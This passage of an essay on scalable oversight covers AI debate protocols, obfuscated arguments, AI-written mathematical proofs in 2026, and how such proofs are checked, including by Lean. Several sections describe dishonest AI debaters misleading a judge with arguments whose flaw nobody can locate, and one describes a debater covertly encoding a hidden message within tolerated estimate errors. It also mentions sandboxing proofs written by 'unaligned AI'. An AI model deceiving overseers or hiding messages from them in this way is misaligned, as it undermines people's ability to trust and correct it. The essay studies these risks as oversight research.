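Bob could instead ask the judge to distrust the whole argument because it has so many places to go wrong, but the same reasoning would also discredit sound arguments. If the judge is 99.9% confident of each step in a sound argument of 1,000 steps, and the doubts are independent, the judge's confidence that every step is true is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In an argument of the same length with exactly one false step in an unknown place, each step also has a 99.9% chance of being true. A judge who examines the steps one at a time finds the same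 probabilities in both arguments. In the flawed argument, the 0.1% doubts add up to certainty that one step is false, but only someone who already knows that the conclusion is false can tell.

A dishonest critic can use this against a sound argument by insisting that it has an error somewhere. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who shows that a question cannot be settled. They also warned that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can be certain.

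### What happened when people debated

*Writeup* describes experiments that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, in which people, mostly team members and contractors, stood in for AI debaters. One debater honestly defended the correct answer to a question, and the other defended a clearly worse answer by whatever means worked. The team aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

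Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful understanding but little mathematics. One is about an ice cube with a large air bubble in it, floating in water. Does the water level rise, fall or stay the same when the ice melts? (It stays the same.) The team wanted questions that debaters could answer with confidence but that attentive judges often got wrong.

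Finding good judges took some effort. Workers from an online marketplace rushed through the task. The team then tried smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, but these judges did not decide reliably either. To find judges who could reason but did not know the physics, Barnes and Christiano screened online workers in the 2020 experiments and accepted those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and at least one easy physics question wrongly.

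In free-form debates, the dishonest side often won by being evasive. Debaters pretended not to understand a question, answered it with another question, or repeated the most persuasive part of their case. The team therefore divided debates into structured rounds. In each round, both debaters make a few claims within 250 characters and object to specific claims by the other side. The next round covers only one disputed claim.

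Framing was harder to deal with. A dishonest debater could break a problem down misleadingly, so that individually true claims led to the wrong answer, while the honest debater could only attack. The new rules had both debaters present a case and attack the other's at the same time. A later rule let them dispute which answer the claims in a round supported, so an honest debater could challenge the inference even when every claim was true.

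Ambiguity caused the most trouble. In one debate about a floating iceberg with air inside, a debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases and so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but this does not make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement does not increase. The debater used whichever meaning made the challenged step true.

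The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made a claim. The copy does not know which step the questioner will challenge, so it cannot adjust its answer. If it answers consistently, its answers expose one of the steps as false, and if it does not, the questioner can show the judge the contradiction. AI models are easy to copy, but for people the team suggested going back and replaying the debate, or putting the question to a teammate who has seen only the earlier part.

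Barnes and Christiano also changed the scoring rule so that debaters do best by stating their real probabilities. If the judge instead picks whoever was closer to the truth, a dishonest debater who calls a claim 99.99% certain when the honest figure is 98% will win 98% of the time.

This suggests that many failures of human debate come from loose rules rather than from limits on what people can judge. The evidence that the repaired rules work is weaker, because the team was still improving them and reported no final accuracy figure.

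### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

One problem remained after these repairs. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often make an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano showed with a little logic how to construct one. Alice wants to defend a false claim, *F*. She picks some other claim, *A*, that is as likely to be true as false and that nobody present can settle. She then asserts two things:

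- *A* is true.
- If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If *A* is true, the second assertion is false because *F* is false. If *A* is false, the first assertion is false, and the second counts as true because logicians treat an "if" statement with a false premise as true. Bob can't tell which assertion is false without working out whether *A* is true. When he challenges either one, Alice supports it with two more of the same kind. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 assertions, one of them false, as in the example above.

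Alice does not know which assertion is false either, and she need not be cleverer than Bob. She only needs enough claims that neither of them can settle. This matters for slightly superhuman systems because a dishonest AI could use the method against an opponent of equal ability.

The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say. After many such choices, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

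Barnes and Christiano wrote arguments of this kind about the iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, they could do the same for every physics question they had been studying. They saw no easy way to find the flaws other than looking at every step. The honest arguments they wrote for comparison were also long and fragile. Two had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident of a final step to side with the honest debater.

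An honest debater might try to explain why an argument deserves suspicion. Barnes and Christiano thought this could work in a dispute about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has factors. The honest debater proves that a standard test for composite numbers is reliable and reports that it shows RSA-2048 is composite. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that there are no factors below *X* and none above it. The honest debater cannot say which claim is false without learning something about the factors. But they could persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof would be easy to find, while a factor would not be. If nobody finds a flaw in either argument, that is then good evidence for the proof but poor evidence for the dishonest argument.

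They found this much harder to convey in physics. In the comments, a reader suggested debating whether an argument was of the suspicious kind. The reply was that an expert may judge this from having solved a lot of physics problems and feeling that the approach will get messy. The expert may be right, but cannot turn that experience into steps a layperson can check. Barnes and Christiano thought experts can justifiably be 90% confident far more often than they can write down an argument that would make a layperson equally confident.

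These experiments show that the strategy exists, but not how well it works. Barnes and Christiano gave no rate at which judges accepted obfuscated arguments. When the same reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. Checking every step of an argument this size also seems feasible, at least for an AI. The worry is mainly about arguments too large for either debater to go through. Barnes and Christiano described the problem as a possible *quantitative* limit, under which debate can verify arguments too big for unaided people but not ones that are big compared with the computation used in training.

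Like planted backdoors, obfuscated arguments weaken Christiano's plan because AI critics cannot find the flaw. They aren't an example of what he later asked Wentworth for, since a judge may easily recognize the false step once someone points it out.

### The same problem without an opponent

Amplification has the same weakness, even though it has no dishonest debater. In the comments on *Debate update*, Barnes explained that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is splitting a question into smaller ones that the model cannot answer.

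Suppose someone wants to know whether a 617-digit number is prime and divides the possible factors into ranges. The ranges are still huge, so copies of the model keep dividing them until each copy has a small one, and each replies that its range contains no factor. Almost every reply is true, so each copy is right to be confident in its own. The copies above combine the replies correctly and conclude that the number is prime, even if a quick test would have shown that it is not. According to Barnes, without unpacking the entire tree of questions, one cannot always tell this way of splitting the question from one that gives the right answer.

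Recursive reward modelling has the same weakness when assistants check a long piece of work in parts and each can honestly report that its part is probably fine.

### Writing out the whole argument

An obfuscated argument depends on claims that neither debater can settle. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) prevents this by requiring one debater, Alice, to write out the complete argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The other debater, Bob, names a step he considers wrong, and the judge rules on that step alone. In the simplest version, one human judgment settles the debate, however long the argument is.

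An honest Bob has to be able to predict what a person would say about any step. He reads the whole argument and looks for a step where Alice's version differs from his prediction. A system that can produce a million-step argument can usually also read one, so Bob should be able to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest side needs only slightly more computation than it takes to work through the argument, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

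In practice people disagree, so another version uses probabilities. One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and says that three quarters of raters would find a clear methodological flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks raters. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

This version also assumes that if human judgments shifted slightly across the board, the probability of the final answer would shift by at most *K* times as much. The number of human judgments needed then grows with the square of *K* but not with the length of the argument. It may still be very large, since with *K* equal to 1 the published rules call for about 20 million samples to settle one dispute. The theorem also doesn't cover raters who are consistently wrong about some kinds of question, a case Brown-Cohen and colleagues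 left as an open problem.

People still cannot verify arguments that are too long to write out in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 follow-up, explains how such arguments could arise. An AI may have learned shortcuts from its training data that let it solve a problem quickly, while a version that people could check would be about as long as the training data. If a system needs 100,000 steps to solve a problem, and each step takes another 100,000 to justify to a person, the full argument has ten billion steps.

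Alice could write out only her own 100,000 steps and then expand the one that Bob disputes. This saves nearly all the work but brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments. Some of her steps may be claims that neither debater can settle, and Bob may know that one of them is false without knowing which. The follow-up considers letting Bob test whether Alice can solve problems of that type at all, by giving her similar problems in which he has secretly planted a solution. This works only in some cases.

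Requiring a system that is only slightly superhuman to give its full argument may be enough. If the best people could have reached the same conclusion with somewhat more time, an argument in steps that people can follow should not be impossibly long. The requirement helps least when the system's advantage comes from pattern recognition, as with the physicist who feels that an approach will get messy.

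### Asking for probabilities instead of a location

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives Bob an easier job. Alice still splits her claim into smaller ones, but Bob only estimates how likely each is to be true, instead of having to say which is false. Alice then has to pick an estimate she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how far off the estimate is.

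In the argument with one false step among 1,024, Bob can say that each half has a 50% chance of containing the false step, each quarter a 25% chance, and so on down to 1/1,024 for a single step. Alice doesn't know where the false step is either, so she will almost certainly lead the judge to a true step, where Bob's estimate is off by a tenth of a percentage point, and she gains almost nothing. Obfuscation no longer helps her, because she, rather than Bob, now has to locate an error.

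But a dishonest Bob could give the same estimates for a sound argument. An honest Alice knows that all 1,024 steps are true, yet she too can only show the judge a step where Bob is off by a tenth of a point. The protocol cannot distinguish the two cases, so it rejects the argument in both.

To succeed, an honest Alice needs an argument that does not depend on every detail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a way of splitting a claim into smaller claims *ρ-stable* if, for every error rate *ε*, changing each smaller claim's true answer with probability at most *ε* changes the conclusion with probability at most *ρε*, however the errors are correlated. The lower *ρ* is, the less the conclusion is affected by errors in the smaller claims.

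- If a conclusion requires all of *n* steps to be true, *ρ* is *n*. One error in a random place overturns the conclusion, although each step has only a 1/*n* chance of being the wrong one.
- If a conclusion requires most studies to support it and two thirds do, *ρ* is 4. An adversary has to overturn a quarter of the supporting studies, so each of them is wrong with probability at least 1/4.

An honest Alice must find a stable way to split the claim and know the right answer to every smaller claim that might come up. If she can, she does well against any Bob. Against a dishonest Alice, Bob needs probabilities that she cannot tell apart from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that such probabilities always exist, and that Bob can compute them with more computation than Alice, but not vastly more. This protection doesn't depend on stability, so unstable arguments make the method less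 useful but not less safe.

They compare this to reviewing code. A reviewer often cannot find the bug but can say which parts of a program are likely to have one and ask for tests. If the tests overlap, no single one has to be conclusive.

The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so it can fail on individual ones. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of smaller claims per round. With ten claims, this factor is about a billion. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy using the true answers, so nobody could run the procedure, and training would have to find a good Bob in some other way.

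The main theorem was wrong in the paper's first version, which appeared in June 2025, because the definition of stability was faulty. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and joined as co-authors for the corrected version of July 2026.

### A random check with the right odds

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Alice splits her claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. Bob then calculates *ρ*, which measures how easily errors in her answers could overturn the conclusion. If *ρ* exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that claim.

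Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support a statistical assumption, and lists 66 that she says do. If most of the 99 do not, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can then pick one of the 66 at random and have a better than one in four chance of finding a false claim, even if he knows nothing about the papers. If she had listed only 50, a single error would overturn the majority and Bob's chance could be as low as 1 in 50, so he would object that her argument is too fragile.

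Debate can greatly reduce the number of claims people have to check. If each claim splits into 99 smaller ones through five levels, the full argument has about 9.5 billion claims at the lowest level. With *ρ* at 4, one pass through the debate catches a false conclusion with probability at least 1/4^5, or 1/1,024. About 3,000 passes therefore catch it with 95% probability, and each pass requires at most one human judgment.

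An honest Bob needs far less than in the earlier protocols. He only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the smaller claims, and doesn't have to know or even estimate which of them are false. An honest Alice still needs the right answers and a sturdy argument. In return, the guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than with prover-estimator debate, where Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's.

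The protocol doesn't help with an argument in which every step is essential. If each round splits such an argument in two, *ρ* is 2, and ten rounds give a 1/1,024 chance of catching the flaw, no better than blind guessing. Li and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable if Bob and the judge can learn about human judgments only by asking for them one at a time. To be right 95% of the time about an argument with 1,024 separate essential steps, Bob and the judge must together check at least 922 of them.

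Bob can do nearly all of this checking by predicting the judgments, as he does when Alice writes out her whole argument. The lower bound therefore applies to the total amount of checking, not to the person's share. That total hardly matters for an argument of 1,024 steps, but it might for one of ten billion.

The condition might be easier to avoid if people knew more about the structure of human judgment. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, presents a method that needs no opponent. According to Li and colleagues, this method works when the result can survive errors in a small fraction of the human answers, or when the answers follow a certain kind of algebraic formula. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could use the internal structure of human judgment the way the classical proofs use that of a computation.

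How much this limits oversight depends on which arguments overseers need to check. Both stability papers argue that people should distrust a conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgments all being right, which is sensible advice for reviewing scientific literature. But overseers often most want to know whether a plan has a hidden flaw, and the claim that it has none is fragile because it is true only if every part of the plan is sound. Mathematical proofs are fragile in the same way. For these, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

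### Steering a judge with accurate statements

All these protocols are designed to produce a correct verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* examines what else a judge may take away from a debate. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is with evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, or with equally good evidence that does not. The verdict is correct either way, but the debater has chosen what the judge learns about maintenance, which was not the question being debated.

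The paper analyzes this in the version of doubly-efficient debate that uses probabilities. Because no debater can estimate a probability exactly, the rules tolerate small errors. A debater with a hidden message can therefore push every estimate slightly up or down and stay within the tolerance. No single estimate is inaccurate enough to challenge, and the debater's chance of winning hardly changes. But with enough estimates, the record contains most of the message. Its information about the message grows until then at least in proportion to the number of estimates times the square of the push, so a debater who makes each push half as large needs four times as many estimates.

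Letting the opponent challenge a persistent drift is a partial remedy. The judge averages the errors over a run of recent estimates, which tends to cancel honest errors but not deliberate pushes. By averaging over 100 estimates, the judge can detect a drift about ten times smaller than a single estimate would reveal, but this takes more work.

The theorems measure how much information is in the record, not whether a judge would notice it or believe anything because of it. The paper reports no experiments with people and doesn't show that such a debater could obtain a wrong verdict. But the theorems do mean that a judge can correctly confirm every disputed step, reach the right conclusion, and still have received a message that the debater chose and that went undetected under the rules.

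## AI-written mathematics that people check by reading

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems began to write mathematical proofs faster than specialists could read them. This is close to a natural experiment on the question Christiano and Wentworth argued about, because the system behind the proofs could solve problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve, and people then had to decide which proofs to believe. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem.

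### 722 manuscripts

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. By 21 September, the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, and the pace surprised the company's own mathematicians. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the model on 372 problems across most of mathematics. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), on Lance Fortnow's site, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science alone, including one on the speed of matrix multiplication and one on scheduling jobs on three identical machines.

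Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. In one of the two exceptions, a person edited the write-up to make it easier to read. The average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

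Many of the manuscripts came with a version in Lean that a computer can check, but others had only the written argument, and OpenAI warned that some of these "could have issues". It promised to fix errors quickly and keep every earlier version public. One mathematician who had worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of the model's best-known proof, doubted that anyone had properly checked all the results.

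OpenAI published roughly one result for every eleven problems it tried, so the quality of the collection depends heavily on how well it filtered the attempts. When most attempts fail, even a strict filter can leave many errors for readers to find. Suppose the model had written a plausible proof for all 4,000 problems and 350 of the proofs were correct. A filter that kept every correct proof and rejected 99% of the wrong ones would let through about 37 wrong proofs, nearly a tenth of the total kept. If it rejected only 95%, about a third of the remaining proofs would be wrong. The model may well have reported that it couldn't solve most of the problems, in which case there would have been far fewer wrong proofs to filter out.

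Reading is also slow. At OpenAI's average time per result, the 372 results took about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If a specialist needed a 40-hour week for each manuscript, which is only a guess, reading all 722 would take one person about 14 years. The work is hard to share because few people know enough about any one of these subjects to referee a paper on it. The mathematician Henry Cohn had warned in September that publishing AI-generated solutions without verifying them can irresponsibly shift a lot of work onto other researchers (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*).

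Readers also had less help than a judge in a debate would have. OpenAI had not released the model, so outside mathematicians could not ask it to expand a step they did not follow. The company published only ten summaries of the model's reasoning. A week earlier, an independent group of mathematicians that advised the company had asked AI labs to stop testing hard problems on private models and to publish the prompts, time and cost behind each result.

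### One wrong sign

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts less than 24 hours after the release because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. One of the three, dated 18 September, concerned a case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem about which features of a geometric space come from shapes defined by polynomial equations.

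A wrong sign can invalidate a proof because proofs often need two quantities to cancel. If an author writes *x* − *x* where the correct expression is *x* + *x*, the total is 2*x* instead of zero, and every later step that relies on the zero is unjustified. The newer debate protocols do not help with fragile arguments like these.

The withdrawal shows that this flaw was easy to confirm. Once someone points to the sign, a specialist can redo one calculation and see which later steps used it. OpenAI accepted the error and traced its consequences through two other papers within a day of publishing them. Christiano's scale runs from flaws that take an hour to recognize to flaws that take a hundred hours, and this one was near the easy end.

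Finding the error was evidently harder. At least one of the three papers was 18 days old when OpenAI published it, and the company's checks in that time had not caught the error. It is not clear who or what did. If an AI system found the error and people then checked it, the case is a small success for the plan that Christiano and Leike favor. If a mathematician found it by reading, the case shows that unaided experts can still sometimes catch what the company's checks missed.

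People can confirm that a step in a proof is wrong without knowing whether the result can be saved. Nie and colleagues ran an AI reviewing method on 11 OpenAI preprints, which may or may not be among the 722. Each preprint claimed to solve a central problem in its field. The researchers report that the method found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, which OpenAI's internal models had missed and human experts confirmed. After revisions, the main conclusions of all 11 still stood.

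So an overseer who rejected every proof containing a real mistake would have rejected 11 important results that an overseer who asked only whether the theorems were true would have accepted. A judge in a debate would need to know which of these standards to apply. The second is harder to apply, because deciding whether a mistake is fatal requires working out whether another argument could replace the broken one, which can be a research problem in itself.

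These mistakes also show a mild form of the selection that worried Wentworth. As far as anyone knows, the model was trying to write correct proofs. But if a company discards every attempt in which its checkers find a mistake, any mistakes left in the published papers are ones the checkers missed. A reader who rechecks the papers with similar models may miss them too.

### A human proof, checked with AI

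AI reviewers can also search human proofs. On 20 November 2026, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who worked without AI. It sets out a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which specifies where certain functions that encode information about prime numbers can equal zero. According to Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Vakil released the draft a year earlier than planned, on the day that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof made with Claude and written entirely in Lean. The number theorist Brian Conrad had already been reading Masullo's draft for months.

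About eight hours later, Vakil added a note that several people had reported problems in the proof that they had found with the help of different AI models. A person would have had to read about two pages a minute to finish the draft in that time, so the models must have done most of the searching.

The implications for verification depend on whether the reported problems are real. A model can list plausible objections to a 940-page proof in minutes, and some may come from misunderstanding a definition 600 pages earlier. If several people using different models independently reported the same gap, that would be fairly good evidence that the gap is real. If they all reported different gaps, the draft might have many errors, or many of the reports might be false alarms. Either way, Masullo and Conrad would have to check the reports one by one, which is the part of the work that AI had not made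 faster.

Alpöge's proof is of little help to people checking Masullo's argument. A computer has confirmed that Alpöge's proof establishes the Riemann hypothesis, so at least that part of Masullo's conclusion is true, but a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. Knowing that a theorem is true is therefore weaker evidence for a particular proof than a working attack is for a reported software vulnerability, because the attack shows that the vulnerability itself is real.

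### How often checkers miss a wrong proof

Researchers cannot estimate how often checkers fail from incidents like these, because nobody knows how many errors there were to find. Measuring the failure rate requires proofs that experts have already classified as right or wrong.

Early in 2026, the best-known source of such proofs was First Proof, a set of ten research problems from leading mathematicians who had already solved them. In February, OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model that its later systems have long since surpassed. OpenAI warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in these specialized fields was hard to establish without expert review. According to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, experts judged one proof that OpenAI had been confident about to be incorrect, and after their feedback the company thought at least five of its proofs were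 probably correct. Specialists were still assessing several others. They had an advantage that overseers of a stronger system would lack, because the people who set the problems already had their own proofs.

In 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev introduced BrokenMath, a benchmark that measures how readily models "prove" false statements. They altered competition problems so that the statements to be proved were no longer true. GPT-5, the best model they tested, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. That figure is out of date because models have improved enormously since, but the test is worth repeating on current models because it directly measures how much a fluent proof is worth as evidence.

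*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) used 21 proofs from First Proof, of which experts had found 11 valid and 10 invalid. A model that judged each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10 invalid ones. The other two looked rigorous but contained false mathematics on topics where the model's knowledge was weak.

Sun then had an AI agent work through each proof step by step:

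1. The agent rewrites a step in more detail and records where each fact comes from: the proof itself, the outside literature or trivial background knowledge.
2. If it can justify everything, it marks the step as verified. If it can't, the step stays open.
3. It marks a step as flawed only when it can state exactly what is wrong, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem. It then has to check its own objection.
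4. It accepts the proof only if it has verified every step.

The agent rejected all 10 invalid proofs but failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones. One of these 3 was about a subgroup of a certain kind of Lie group. Specialists take for granted that Lie groups of this kind are linear, which roughly means that their elements can be written as matrices. The general definition does not guarantee this, so the agent did not assume it.

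This may be the most useful case in the study. The agent's objection followed the definition but was wrong by the custom of the field. A judge from another branch of mathematics could look up the definition, agree with the objection, and reject a valid proof. To rule correctly, the judge would need to know the custom, which specialists rarely write down. A dishonest critic could use this kind of false objection to block good work, and the agent did not need great intelligence to produce this one.

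The counts are too small to estimate rates reliably. The two methods differ by two invalid proofs, and a checker that misses a quarter of all wrong proofs would still catch ten out of ten wrong proofs about 6% of the time.

### Judging one alleged error

Sun's agent tries to establish that a proof is correct. Nie and colleagues start from the idea that judging one alleged error is easier, so they split reviewing into finding possible errors and ruling on each one. In the standard version, a model looks for errors in the whole proof, then in each half, then in each quarter. For each alleged error, the model gets the full proof again and decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or fatal. It judges each error 16 times, and the method rejects the proof if the share of "fatal" verdicts on any one error reaches a set threshold.

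They used two fairly weak models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 mini, to imitate a situation where the problems are too hard for the judge. The models had no access to reference solutions or proof-checking software.

On proofs from First Proof, gpt-oss-120b was better at judging specific alleged errors than at judging whole proofs. Its AUROC was 0.90 on alleged errors and 0.68 on whole proofs. AUROC is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen good case above a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. This result directly supports Christiano's claim that confirming a flaw is easier than checking work from scratch, although it comes from one weak model rather than from people.

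A score of 0.90 may still not be enough, because a long proof attracts many objections. If a judge upholds only 1% of false alarms, and a critic raises 20 separate false alarms against a valid proof, the judge will uphold at least one of them about 18% of the time. A critic that can keep objecting can therefore get a valid proof rejected even if the judge is right about nearly every objection.

Nie and colleagues dealt with this by limiting the share of valid proofs that a method may reject. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that gpt-oss-120b caught with that limit set at 5%. In the "voting" method, the model judges the whole proof 16 times. The last column shows results with added training in telling fatal errors from minor or imaginary ones.

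| Source of the proofs | Voting | Separate search and ruling | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify (proofs by AI models) | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| First Proof (research level) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

Taking more votes on whole proofs did not close the gap. Nie and colleagues tried up to 64 votes, and the share of invalid proofs caught levelled off. Asking again does not help here, just as it does not help with the human judge who has a fixed misunderstanding.

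Filtering reduces the number of proofs that experts must read, but only partly. If one candidate proof in 20 is valid, an expert with no filter has to read 20 proofs on average to find a valid one. At the research-level rates in the table, voting reduces this to about 14, and the trained version reduces it to between 8 and 9. The trained version still passes 38% of the invalid research-level proofs to the expert, and these are the ones whose flaws the model could not find or recognize. The rates may somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Nie and colleagues set the rejection thresholds using the same valid proofs on which they tested it.

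The method works better with newer models. With frontier models doing the searching and ruling, it found a mistake in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. People had missed the mistake, as had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro in 12 rounds of review. The method also accepted AI-written proofs of three open conjectures related to the Langlands program, a set of ideas that links number theory to other fields, and experts then confirmed those proofs.

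### Errors that nobody has found

The number of known errors depends at least as much on how carefully people have checked as on how many errors there are. Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, or 0.4%, but that is almost no evidence of how many are wrong, because hardly anyone could have read more than a few of them in a day. If careful readers had finished 30 by then, three withdrawals would suggest an error rate of 10%, and even that would be misleading, because all three came from a single error. When Nie and colleagues closely examined 11 OpenAI preprints, they found mistakes in every one.

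A different bias matters more for the dispute between Christiano and Wentworth. A company withdraws a paper only after somebody has convinced it that the paper is wrong. If a critic pointed out a real flaw that nobody could confirm, the company would not withdraw the paper, and it would still count as correct. Lists of withdrawals therefore contain only flaws that people could confirm, however common flaws that nobody could confirm may be.

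To look for the other kind, mathematicians would have to record every objection to an AI-written proof, including those that led nowhere, with the dates when someone raised it and when experts agreed about it. They should then study the objections still unsettled after months of work. The reports about Masullo's draft would be a good place to start.

Researchers can also estimate how many errors remain by comparing the errors that two sets of checkers find. Suppose human readers find 20 errors in a collection of papers and an AI reviewer finds 30, with 15 errors on both lists. The AI reviewer found three quarters of the errors that people found. If it also found three quarters of all the errors, there are 40 in total. The two lists together contain 35, so five are still missing. The estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to find, which is likely.

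Planting errors in correct proofs measures the detection rate more reliably, but only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. A better test would be to try to translate into Lean a random sample of the manuscripts that have no Lean version. Lean will reject a wrong step even if every reader has accepted it. Some attempts would fail only because the translation is difficult, so people would still have to examine each failure, but they would know which line to check.

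## Proofs checked by computer that nobody can read

Mathematicians had trouble checking very long proofs well before AI wrote any. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that equal balls cannot be packed more densely than in a greengrocer's stack of oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. The proof was about 250 pages long and relied on large computer calculations. Twelve referees spent about four years on it. They reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but could not check everything and had run out of energy.

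Hales then set out to produce a formal proof, which spells out every logical step so that a computer can check it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the proof took about 20 work-years and runs to about 500,000 lines. AI has since taken over most of this labour. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in the 1990s. The AI wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, which would have taken about 520 work-years at the Kepler project's pace.

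### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is now the most popular language among mathematicians who write formal proofs. *Lean*, a set of introductory slides on the website of Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, includes a small proof that 3 is odd. A number *n* is odd if *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some *k*, so the user supplies 1 as the value of *k*. Lean's kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects proofs, calculates that 2 × 1 + 1 is 3 and accepts the proof. If the user supplies 2 instead, the result is 5 and the kernel rejects the proof.

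In a long proof, too, every step has to follow from a fixed set of logical rules or cite something the kernel has already accepted. Authors rarely write these steps by hand. They use commands or an AI to find them, and nobody has to trust either because the kernel checks whatever they produce. Authors can also cite Mathlib, a shared library built since 2017. Hales counts nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions in it.

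How much checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest authors, who may make mistakes, from malicious ones, who try to mislead, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. An honest proof can usually be trusted if the kernel accepts it and it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Any gap or added assumption appears in the proof's list of axioms.

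Malicious proofs are harder to deal with because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while a computer is building it. That code could change how Lean reads the theorem, or tamper with the computer. The manual therefore recommends a stricter procedure, using a program called Comparator, for high-risk cases, among which it lists "unaligned AI":

1. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file, which contains the statement of the theorem and no proof.
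2. The untrusted author submits a proof.
3. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment that hidden code should not be able to escape, and exports the result as plain data.
4. It checks that the theorem in the submission matches the challenge, including every definition behind it, and that the proof uses no extra axioms.
5. Several independently written kernels check the exported proof.

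Readers still have to trust that Lean's logic is consistent, that Comparator and the sandbox work, and that no bug affects all the kernels at once. Every Lean user depends on these assumptions, so many people have a reason to test them. Readers also have to trust that the challenge file states the theorem people think it states, and someone has to judge that separately for each theorem.

### Seventeen million lines

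The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs and encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it became the most famous open problem in mathematics.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Alpöge had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument. According to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), only one file contained comments. A person reading one line a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 140 years to read the whole proof.

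The next day, the volunteers who maintain Lean's library certified the proof. Their statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answers four questions that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard had asked in a blog post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), eight days before Alpöge's release.

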